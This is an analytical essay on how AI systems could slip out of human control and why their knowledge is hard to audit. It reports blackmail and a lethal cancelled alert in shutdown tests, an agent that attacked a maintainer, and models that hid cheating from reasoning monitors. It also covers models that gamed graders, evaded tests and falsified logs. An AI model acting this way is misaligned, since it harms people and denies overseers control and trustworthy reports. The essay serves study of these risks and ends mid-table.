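In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company. The model read emails saying that another system would replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that in most runs the model threatened to reveal the affair.

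The next month, Anthropic published a wider set of tests on 16 models from several developers. In the main test, the model managed a company's email and had instructions to promote American industry. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Nobody told it to use the affair against him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). In a more extreme version, the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die, and most of the models did so in at least some runs. That version is closer to the system in this scenario because the model combined what it had read with control over a safety service.

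The setup was highly artificial. The researchers blocked the ordinary ways of objecting and put the secret close to the shutdown notice, whereas in a real inbox both would be scattered among thousands of routine messages. Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in real use. The models may also have treated the story as fiction, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55 per cent of runs) than when it wrote that it was in a test (6.5 per cent). If it believed what it wrote, more realistic tests might produce more blackmail.

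Later Claude models did much better. Anthropic says every model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test (The Next Web, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes the earlier behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When given unfamiliar work as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction, and continued the prompt as a dramatic story. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

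Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also explained why the good choice was right, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma, worked at least as well. This result is better evidence that the model had learned something general, because the conversations did not resemble the tests.

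A score of zero on the blackmail test does not by itself show that a model will behave well in other situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that such training lowers the score without reducing misalignment in other checks. Anthropic acknowledges that Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Opus 4.5. Later models' zeros are stronger evidence of good behavior because Anthropic did not train those models on such scenarios, although their training data may have included descriptions of the test.

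In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that recent models from several companies still sometimes acted against instructions in new simulations. They also mention a real case in which a volunteer who maintains the programming library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

A system with everyone's medical, bank and location records could find damaging secrets about very many people, including some of those who approve its access. But blackmail would be risky for the system, because a single victim who reports it gives everyone else a reason to shut the system down, whereas in the email test only the executive mattered to the outcome.

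### Persuasion with and without a profile

Persuasion is less likely to provoke an alarm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the University of Oxford compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026). In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in each group's ratings with the change after a neutral chat.

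| Persuader | Average change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to send 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

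In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after they had discussed a policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on new donations had disappeared. This makes lasting mass persuasion seem difficult, but a system would need to persuade an engineer only briefly to get one connection approved.

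These results come from paid volunteers who were willing to discuss politics with a stranger. An employee who guards a control system has more than £1 at stake and may be under orders to refuse. The experiments also compared AI with people, rather than AI with and without private data about its audience.

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether private data makes AI models more persuasive. They ran experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models, giving some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and training others with further facts, such as age and party. Using this data added 0.43 points to the change in opinion on average, and no method of using it added more than one point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points.

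Other studies give larger figures but are harder to interpret. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues as showing that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent. But that figure compares GPT-4 that had personal data with human persuaders who had none, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using a model instead of a person. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports that user profiles improved persuasion scores by 18 per cent on average, but AI models, not people, gave the scores.

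In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals written for a different sort of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones in both. If a system builds profiles by linking records, mistakenly linking records from different people could therefore make its appeals less persuasive than generic ones.

The profiles in these experiments contained little information, and nobody appears to have tested years of bank, medical and movement data. On present evidence, though, a profile does little to make an argument more persuasive. It would probably be more useful for choosing whom to approach and when, or for impersonating someone the target trusts. Stix and colleagues advise operators to plan for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access.

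Having data on many people would not make it easy for an AI system to persuade one of them to give it access. Suppose the system asks employees one at a time for a password they are forbidden to share. Each has a 2 per cent chance of agreeing and a 5 per cent chance of reporting the request. If the system keeps asking until one of these happens, there is a five in seven chance that someone reports it before anyone agrees. A good profile could help the system find the people most likely to agree, but it would still be at a disadvantage in a workplace where people report strange requests without fear of blame.

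### Handing over decisions one at a time

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people can also lose power without an AI system threatening them, tricking them or rebelling. Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does most of this work more cheaply, those institutions lose a strong reason to keep people satisfied. Citizens can still vote and sue, but strikes no longer have much effect. Companies that rely on AI may then lobby for laws that suit them, which weakens people's position further.

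Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that depend on oil revenue, where governments can rely less on taxpayers and many have been less accountable to them. Norway is a counterexample, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. People might also use AI to watch officials and defend their own interests, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that anyone who keeps slower humans involved will lose out to competitors. That may be true of a trading firm, but it is less clear for a court or a benefits office, which has no competitors.

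Trust in an AI system may grow through familiarity alone. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with an AI model on five consecutive days. How competent and useful participants found the model, and how close they felt to it, changed more with repeated use than with its access to their personal information. The study covered only five days of advice about friends and partners, so its findings may not apply to a government that depends on a payments system.

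### A benefits office without caseworkers

Suppose a benefits office has 400 caseworkers, who each handle 500 claims a month. It introduces an AI system that checks records, decides claims and orders payments. The system works well, so the office does not replace staff who leave. After five years, 40 caseworkers remain. The office has closed its paper archive and ended the contract for its old payment software, which nobody had used for years.

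Auditors then discover that the system wrongly refuses 1 per cent of claims, or 2,000 a month, and that its supplier can't explain why. If the director switches it off, her 40 caseworkers can handle only 20,000 claims a month, leaving 180,000 households without a decision. If each caseworker could train three recruits in six months, restoring the old staffing level would take a year, and the trainers would have little time for claims. The director still has the legal authority and the means to switch the system off, but she leaves it on because switching it off would harm 90 times as many households as the fault does.

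This loss of control was avoidable. In a typical month, perhaps 12,000 of the claims are new or have changed. If the office kept a separate copy of the previous month's decisions and a simple way to order payments, it could repeat the payments on the other 188,000 for a month or two. The 40 caseworkers could decide the 12,000 by hand and still have time to review 8,000 of the system's refusals. The fallback would require some storage, a second link to the bank and a few practice days a year. It is easy to cut from a budget because it seems useless until the day people need it.

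Some governments make sure such fallbacks exist. Few people in Sweden still use cash, but the law requires the country's largest banks to keep handling it. People can also take decisions back from automated systems, though slowly, as they did with Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme used a crude automated calculation to demand money from more than 400,000 people, many of whom owed nothing. Legal challenges helped end it, and the government repaid the money. Officials could stop the scheme without interrupting anyone's benefits because the agency did not rely on it to make payments.

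### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues combine deliberate pursuit and gradual handover in one argument. Its steps are roughly these:

1. AI systems will keep becoming more capable, including in ways that could help to cause loss of control.
2. Commercial and strategic pressure will lead people to give them wide access and authority in critical settings, or the systems will gain these for themselves.
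3. Society will therefore reach a "state of vulnerability", in which one serious failure would be enough to cause loss of control.
4. Nobody can guarantee that these systems will never be misaligned and never malfunction while in use.
5. Safeguards must contain every such failure, and each change to a system or its surroundings is another "roll of the dice".
6. Loss of control will therefore probably happen sooner or later.

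The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a repeated risk will eventually lead to failure. If the risk of losing control were 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one loss in a century would be 63 per cent. But if the risk began at 1 per cent and halved each year, the total chance would stay just under 2 per cent however long people waited, even though the yearly risk never reached zero. To keep the total low, the risk from each system has to fall fast enough to outweigh the growing number of systems, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate whether it will.

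Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that no complex technology has ever operated without unknown ways to fail. But operators only need to stop a fault before it becomes a catastrophe, and engineers often manage that. They repaired the router fault behind the FAA's ground stop, for example, and nothing in the system resisted the repair. Ordinary malfunctions could plausibly cause bounded loss of control (great damage that people eventually contain). The loss would be permanent only if every attempt at recovery also failed, which is much more likely if a capable system is working against the repair.

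Stix and colleagues think layered safeguards could, at least in theory, prevent loss of control indefinitely. Their argument is therefore best read as a warning against relying on a single safeguard or on the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the claim that society will drift into losing control of an AI system. They distinguish a model's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. Even a very capable model gets much of its power from the permissions that people and institutions grant it. An operator can limit these permissions, monitor their use and install fail-safes, as engineers already do with other machines.

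Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to take decades in areas where mistakes are dangerous. New methods may appear in months, but organisations still have to build products, test them, change their routines and satisfy regulators. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. A system that took its instructions far too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it control of a power grid. Google's gradual handover of data-centre cooling to AI fits this account.

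Critics can reply that software doesn't always need a new building. If a company has already connected its cameras, payments or records, one administrator can extend an AI system's access in an afternoon. A system can also gain access that nobody granted, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better security would have stopped those agents, and that companies learn from such failures. But their optimism then depends on operators applying the limits despite the commercial pressure that worries Stix and colleagues.

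The argument that adoption will be slow is probably strongest for power stations and water plants, where regulators and safety engineers can stop a project. It is weaker for payments, hiring and benefits, where a wrong decision usually harms one person at a time and nothing visibly breaks. In the scenario, private data would also be most useful in these areas.

### The danger from owners

If an AI system's power comes from its permissions, it matters who grants them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. Today this requires thousands of soldiers, police and officials, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Obedient AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, secret loyalties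 built into widely used models, and a few people's exclusive access to the most capable systems.

Xinjiang's police platform still depended on thousands of officials, any of whom could have hindered it by being slow, careless or merciful, though evidently too few did. A system that read the sensors and blocked cards, transit passes and doors itself would need far fewer people to carry out its orders. Persuasive AI could add to this advantage. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that influence may go to those who can afford the best systems, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

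Davidson and colleagues have the better evidence for motive, because history contains many people who tried to seize power, while the evidence that AI systems would do so comes mostly from artificial tests. This makes misuse the more likely danger in the near term, but the two dangers are connected. A ruler who replaced his officials with AI would also have removed the people most able to notice and correct its faults, and if it later stopped obeying him, he might have nobody left to act against it. An AI's secret loyalty is also a kind of hidden goal, so some methods researchers use to look for misalignment may help to find it.

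However, the remedies can conflict. Giving one director sole command of the system makes it easier to stop in an emergency but also easier for her to abuse. Requiring five people to approve every order protects against that abuse, but may delay the response by an hour when the system is failing. A city could reduce the conflict by letting any one of several people stop the system while requiring several to expand its powers or restart it.

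### Evidence that would separate the views

These views lead to different expectations, and people could check some of them within a few years.

| What to measure | Result that would increase concern | Result that would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| How often AI agents take access they don't need, in realistic tests unlike their training | The rate rises with capability | It falls towards zero and stays there in newer models |
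| How operators of critical services move from AI advice to AI action | They switch within months and seldom reverse the decision | They take years and withdraw permissions after failures |
| How long offices need to restore their work without AI, in yearly drills | The time grows every year | It stays short as use of AI increases |
| How many people must cooperate before an owner can turn the system against the public | The number falls towards one | Courts, staff and outside bodies can still block the order |

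The first measurement is relevant to deliberate power-seeking, and the second to Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. The drills would test for gradual disempowerment and are probably the easiest of the four to run, because an office doesn't need to understand how its AI system works to run one. A long recovery time would be a warning even if the system had never made a serious mistake.

Outsiders find it hardest to establish how many people's cooperation the owner needs to use the system. An organisation chart may list ten people who must approve an order, even though one administrator's account can bypass them all. After an incident, the owner usually also controls the records that could show whether a person gave the order or the system acted on its own.

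## Why the system's knowledge may be impossible to audit

Suppose the system blocks Katherine Byrne's bank card, and a court orders its owner to open the records to an auditor. An audit is an examination, usually after the fact, of what a system holds, what it did and why. The auditor needs different records for each of four questions: what data the system held about Byrne, where copies of the data went, what the system could infer from the data, and why it blocked her card.

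| Question | Records that would help | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|
| What data does the system hold? | A catalogue of every table, field and source | Staff leave data out, or merge sources without noting which fact came from where |
| Where did the copies go? | Data lineage, a record of every copy and everything made from it | People copy data outside the software that keeps the record |
| What can the system infer? | A log of its answers, and tests of what it can work out | Nobody can list all the possible questions in advance |
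| Why did it act? | A log of its actions, its written reasoning, and measurements of the model's inner workings | The reasoning may omit what mattered, and the measurements are hard to interpret |

### What the system holds

An auditor can test a data catalogue by picking a few hundred items at random and tracing each to the hospital, bank or camera that supplied it. This exposes data of unknown origin. To find data missing from the catalogue, she has to start from the disks and incoming feeds and check that each one is listed.

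Finding everything about one person is harder. The hospital's records list Byrne as Kate Walsh, so a search for "Byrne" would miss her medical file. The auditor has to repeat the record linkage, with the same risk of false and missed links. A catalogue may also name a field without showing much about what it contains. "Caseworker's notes" could include a diagnosis, a rumour or somebody's password. Older software mostly ignored such text, but a language model can read all of it.

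Merged lists are also harder to audit, because a wrong entry may have no traceable source. In October 2026 Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin ordered the US government to halt its investigations of possible noncitizen voters in nine states until the polls closed, though she gave it two days to appeal first. The names came from state and local governments, public information and other sources. According to Boston 25 News' *Federal judge orders Trump administration to halt noncitizen voting investigation*, she called the lists "voluminous and unreliable". She also noted that no federal database records the citizenship of everyone in the country. An auditor would therefore have had no master list to check the names against.

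### Phone records at the NSA

Even a complete catalogue does not show how a system's parts work together. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom and when, but not what they said. The court let analysts search them only for numbers they had specific grounds to link to terrorism. But the agency also kept an alert list of numbers that interested its analysts, and software compared this list with each day's new records. On 15 January 2009 the list contained 17,835 numbers, of which the agency had approved only 1,935 (11 per cent) under the court's standard.

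Courthouse News reported that these violations took place daily from May 2006 to January 2009. They came to light through a conversation rather than an audit. The U.S. government (2009) later told the court that Justice Department lawyers had discussed the alert list at an NSA briefing on 9 January 2009 and emailed the agency the same day to confirm how it worked. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, declared that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system's architecture. He thought this had probably contributed to the inaccurate descriptions officials gave the court.

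The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital privacy group whose lawsuit brought the documents to light, took Alexander's admission to mean that no single person could comprehend the system, which goes further than what he said. People could understand the system once it was their job to do so. Later in 2009 the NSA formed a team of technical, legal and operational experts, who diagrammed the entire flow of data and examined each major component.

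However, the diagram of the NSA's computers couldn't show what other agencies did with the search results. In June 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had uploaded some results to a database that other intelligence agencies could use, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The NSA's alert software followed fixed rules, so a correct diagram stayed correct until a programmer changed something. An AI agent that chooses its own steps could take a different route through the same components every time.

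### Where the copies went

Data lineage is the record of where data came from, who copied them and what people or programs derived from them. Each time a program reads one file and writes another, it logs both files, the time, the account and the operation. These entries form a chart with arrows from each file to everything made from it. The arrows might lead from Byrne's hospital record to a monthly extract, then to a fraud model and a watchlist. If a court orders the owner to delete the hospital record, an engineer can follow the arrows and deal with each item.

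An engineer can trace data this way only inside software that records how the data moves. If an analyst photographs a screen or pastes a table into a message, that step isn't recorded, and the engineer can't trace the data beyond it. Something similar happened in 2026 with data from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

### The Medicaid files

The US health department first gave immigration officials data on millions of Medicaid enrollees in June 2025. In July, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services agreed to give the Department of Homeland Security daily access to the personal data of all 77 million enrollees. The government announced neither arrangement, according to The Independent's *After judge's ruling, HHS authorized to resume sharing some Medicaid data*. A group of states that eventually grew to 22 sued, and Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily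 blocked the transfers on 12 August, according to the timeline in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Improper Sharing of Medicaid Data with ICE*.

On 29 December, Chhabria partly lifted the block. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he noted that the agencies had now published documents explaining their change of policy. He let CMS give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that carries out deportations, only the address, phone number, birth date, Medicaid number, and citizenship and immigration status of people living unlawfully in the 22 states. CMS could not share data on citizens or permanent residents, and if it could not separate their data from the rest, it could share nothing.

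The government may have been unable to separate people who are in the country unlawfully from everyone else in its Medicaid data. Fortune (2026) quoted an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation, which pointed out that researchers cannot do this with the Medicaid data available to them. If the government's data had the same limitation, the order left it with nothing it could lawfully send.

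On 7 January 2026 CMS nevertheless sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. Another dataset, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. The states did not know this and spent more than two months asking what ICE had received. The government's answers appear in the State of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026). On 20 February a government lawyer wrote that ICE was "still trying to wrap its arms around" the unclear cases in a large and complex dataset, and that he had asked it to quarantine the data. On 13 March he wrote that the data remained separate from ICE's enforcement databases and that ICE could filter them for people with final deportation orders. The states inferred that ICE had probably received other people's data too, since otherwise it would have nothing to filter out. Shortly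 before they went back to court on 26 March, the government promised to delete everything ICE had received since the December order.

Adlin (2026) reported in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* that the government agreed at a hearing on 30 April to stop using the 22 states' data for the time being. Chhabria warned that the government could not use the information at all if it could not be careful enough. He paused the sharing in late May, after officials admitted that the January transfers had broken his order.

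The deletion did not work as promised. In July the Justice Department told the court that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the same file again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. ICE staff deleted it, but a broader search a day later found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January dataset. Alberto Briseno, a section chief at ICE, declared that he knew of no other copies, but said the searches had shown how technically difficult it was to assure the court that ICE had found every variation of the file. He promised that ICE would delete any more that turned up.

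On 16 July the states revealed that ICE had also passed the data to Palantir, a data analysis company whose app ELITE shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may deport. The states asked how officials had made sure that Palantir and other contractors deleted the data. The government replied that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that someone had since deleted it from the chat. It also produced a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset on the government's instructions, and that its customers control their own data. That may well be true, but no outsider seems to have checked, and deleting a file from a chat does not delete copies people have already downloaded.

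Chhabria ruled on 3 September that ICE could not have the data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was also sceptical about giving it the data of people with temporary permission to stay. The judge ordered both sides to agree on the injunction's scope, according to *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* (Lotshaw, 2026). The ruling clarified whose data ICE may receive in future, but not whether any of the January copies remained. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, has sued for records that would show how many people's data the government had shared. The agencies missed the legal deadline for producing them, according to American Oversight, a watchdog organisation.

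### Why copies are hard to find

Searching for exact copies is easy. A program calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from a file's contents, and any file with the same hash is almost certainly identical. But if one officer deletes a column or saves the spreadsheet in another format, the hash changes completely. Searching for rare names from the file will find more of these altered copies, but not encrypted files or photographs of a screen. CMS could also have added a few invented people to each copy so that anyone who found a fragment could tell where it came from.

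An auditor can estimate how many copies have been missed if two teams search independently and delete nothing until both have finished. Suppose the first team finds 12 copies and the second finds 10, including eight that the first team also found. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's copies, so it probably found about two-thirds of all copies, which would make the total about 15. Together the teams found 14, so they probably missed about one. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same place, such as employees' home computers. ICE's searches came one after another, with a deletion in between, so their results can't be used to make this estimate.

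### What the system can infer

Even if the auditor found every copy, she would not have a list of what the system could work out from the data. Suppose it has 20 sources, such as tax files, bank payments and phone locations. It can use or ignore each source when it answers a question, which gives 2²⁰ possible selections. Excluding the empty selection and the 20 that contain only one source leaves 1,048,555 combinations. An auditor who checked one combination a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost nine years to check them all, and adding one more source would double that time.

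Testing for any single inference is easier than this number suggests. Whatever the system can infer from three sources, it should also be able to infer from all 20. To test whether it can tell who is pregnant, the auditor can give it all 20 sources at once and compare its answers about volunteers with the truth. If it fails, it will probably fail with fewer sources too, although models sometimes reason better with less irrelevant data. If it succeeds, she has to consider the combinations to decide which sources to remove. Pharmacy purchases and phone locations might reveal a pregnancy, but so might bank payments and calendar entries, in which case removing the pharmacy data would achieve little.

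The auditor also has to think of a question before checking whether the system can answer it. An ordinary database needs a column for pregnancy before it can store whether someone is pregnant, but a language model can infer this on demand without any table containing it. If an official asks which of the water company's engineers are likely to resign, the system creates an answer that did not exist before, and that answer may not be kept unless the system logs it.

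If the system logged every question and answer, an auditor could search the log for questions about health or religion and see who asked them. But an agent can use an inference without stating it. An agent that schedules home inspections, for example, might infer from a resident's purchases that she is ill and put her first on the list, while the log would contain only a date and an address.

### Facts stored in a model's weights

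Some personal data may be stored only in the language model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. In a database, Byrne's address occupies a particular row, which an administrator can find, read and delete. Once the backups and copies are gone too, no query will return it. In the model, one fact affects many weights and each weight helps to store many facts, so the auditor has no row to inspect. She can ask the model about Byrne, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that it never learned the right one.

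The wording of a request can greatly affect what a model reveals. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages that the early model GPT-2 had memorised, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document. Two years later, Milad Nasr, Carlini and others told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It sometimes eventually began to reproduce training text instead, and they extracted more than 10,000 distinct examples for about $200. An auditor who had asked only ordinary questions would probably have concluded that the model was safe.

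The surest way to remove a fact from a model is to train a new model without that fact, which is very expensive for a large model. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). Engineers divide the training data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate small model on each and combine their answers. To delete one person's record, they retrain only the model trained on it, for about a twentieth of the cost. Because each model learns from less data, the combined answers may be worse.

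Engineers can also adjust an existing model until it stops giving the unwanted answer, but this may hide the information without removing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several such methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). Models adjusted with methods designed to keep them useful still retained 21 per cent of the material they were supposed to have forgotten. That share rose to 83 per cent when the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory. An auditor who tested only the original version could therefore miss much of what the model still held.

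Regulators can order an owner to delete the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the face recognition models it had built from users' photographs, along with some of the photographs. Deletion was practical for one company's app but would be much harder for a system that also paid benefits or ran a power grid.

A system like this would probably keep most personal records in databases for the model to look up, which would help auditors. Addresses and bank balances change every day, and retraining a large model each time would cost far too much. The weights matter most where engineers have trained the model on case files or on records of its own past work.

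### Why it acted

The log of the agent's actions might show an auditor that the agent read 40 documents and then sent the bank a command to block Byrne's card, but not which documents led it to do so. If the owner has saved the inputs and the exact version of the model, the auditor can replay the decision with one document removed. Models choose words partly at random, so she has to repeat each test many times. Even then she may learn nothing, because two documents might each have been enough to cause the block, and removing only one of them would not prevent it. To check for this, she would have to test all 780 pairs of documents.

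Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker found this reasoning useful for detecting misbehaviour, since their model sometimes wrote openly that it was going to cheat on a programming task. When they penalised it for writing this during training, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Penalising what a model's reasoning contains can therefore make that reasoning less useful as evidence.

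Models can also leave things out of their reasoning without such training. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Similarly, if a rumour in a caseworker's notes led the agent to block Byrne's card, its reasoning might mention only her late payments. The problem may be getting worse, since OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, had become harder to monitor.

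Interpretability research tries to explain a model from its inner calculations. Researchers train a second network to break these calculations into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea, and then trace how the features affect one another. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. This experiment is stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer than the model's own explanation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the effect.

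The same study gives a good reason not to trust explanations alone. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. Asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn to at school. But the researchers' method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt took a person hours to analyse. Such tools could help an auditor test a suspicion about one decision. They can't yet give a complete explanation of it, let alone of the thousands a large system makes each day. (Whether people could review that many is a separate problem.)

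### What outside auditors can see

All of this assumes that the owner gives the auditor access. With black-box access, she can send the model inputs and see its outputs, as any customer can, while white-box access also lets her examine its weights and internal calculations. Black-box tests can reveal harmful behaviour, but they can miss it if the system detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced pollution until it was over. Researchers found the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road.

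Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues compared the two kinds of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found it, while the team with only black-box access did not. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps. But the successful teams relied heavily on searching the training data, which suggests an auditor should ask for the data and documents behind a model as well as the model itself.

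Outsiders examining government systems often get much less than black-box access. On 21 April 2026 American Oversight sued five US federal agencies over their use of Palantir's software: DHS, ICE, the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It had requested their contracts and communications with Palantir, and their rules on sharing sensitive personal data with the company, but none of the agencies had produced any records. Even if it wins, it will receive documents about what officials agreed to and allowed, not a list of what the software holds or a log of what anyone did with it.

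Official auditors have stronger rights. US agencies have inspectors general who can demand internal records, but they serve inside the government they examine, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. Opening a system to everyone who asks also raises real objections. Its records contain trade secrets and security details, and an auditor who took away a full set of medical files would create another copy that could leak. An owner can meet most of these objections by letting auditors work on its premises, on machines they cannot copy from.

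### How auditors examine banks

Auditors examine large banks every year, although nobody understands everything that happens inside one. They don't need to know how each employee thinks, because they can test the bank's controls, such as a rule that two employees must approve every large transfer, and check a sample of transactions. If an auditor picks 300 transactions at random and finds no errors, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all transactions are wrong, because a higher error rate would almost certainly have shown up in the sample.

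The comparison holds for much of what the system does. When it blocks a card, the issuing bank has its own record, which an auditor can compare with the system's log. The auditor can also check a sample of blocks against the rules and test whether the system's account can open files it should not reach. A sample would also be enough to reveal the benefits office's wrong refusals, even though the supplier could not explain them.

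Random samples are much worse at finding rare, deliberate harm. Suppose the system makes 30 million decisions and wrongly punishes 3,000 people for organising protests. A random sample of 300 decisions has only a 3 per cent chance of including one of those punishments. If the auditor suspects this is happening, she can examine 300 organisers instead and will probably find it at once. Auditors can learn where to look from outside complaints, journalists and whistleblowers.

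Data are also harder to audit than money. A payment that leaves one account must arrive in another, so a missing sum leaves the books unbalanced. When ICE's staff copied the Medicaid file, the original stayed where it was, so the copying created no such imbalance. Inferences are even harder to sample, because nobody has a list of those the system could make.

Bank audits also fail when the auditor relies on evidence from the bank's managers. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years, but in 2020 it could not confirm that €1.9 billion existed, and the company collapsed. An AI system that can edit its own logs would put an auditor in the same position, and OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their logs. The comparison with banks is much stronger if another organisation receives each log entry as the system acts and neither the system nor its owner can change the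 entry afterwards.

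## Whether human reviewers can keep pace

Unlike auditors, reviewers check a system's actions as it works and can stop or reverse them. When a system acts on a whole population, the reviewers' first problem is the number of actions they have to check.

Suppose the system takes ten million consequential actions a day, such as blocking a card, stopping a benefit or adjusting a pump. If each check takes five minutes, checking 1 per cent of the actions would take 500,000 minutes, a day's work for about 1,040 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Checking all of them would take about 104,000 reviewers.

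Suppose also that one action in a million is harmful, or about ten a day. The chance that a random sample contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of harmful actions and n is the number of actions sampled. The term after the minus sign is the chance that every sampled action is harmless.

| Actions checked per day | Reviewers needed | Chance that the sample contains a harmful action | Harmful actions in the sample, on average |
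|---|---|---|---|
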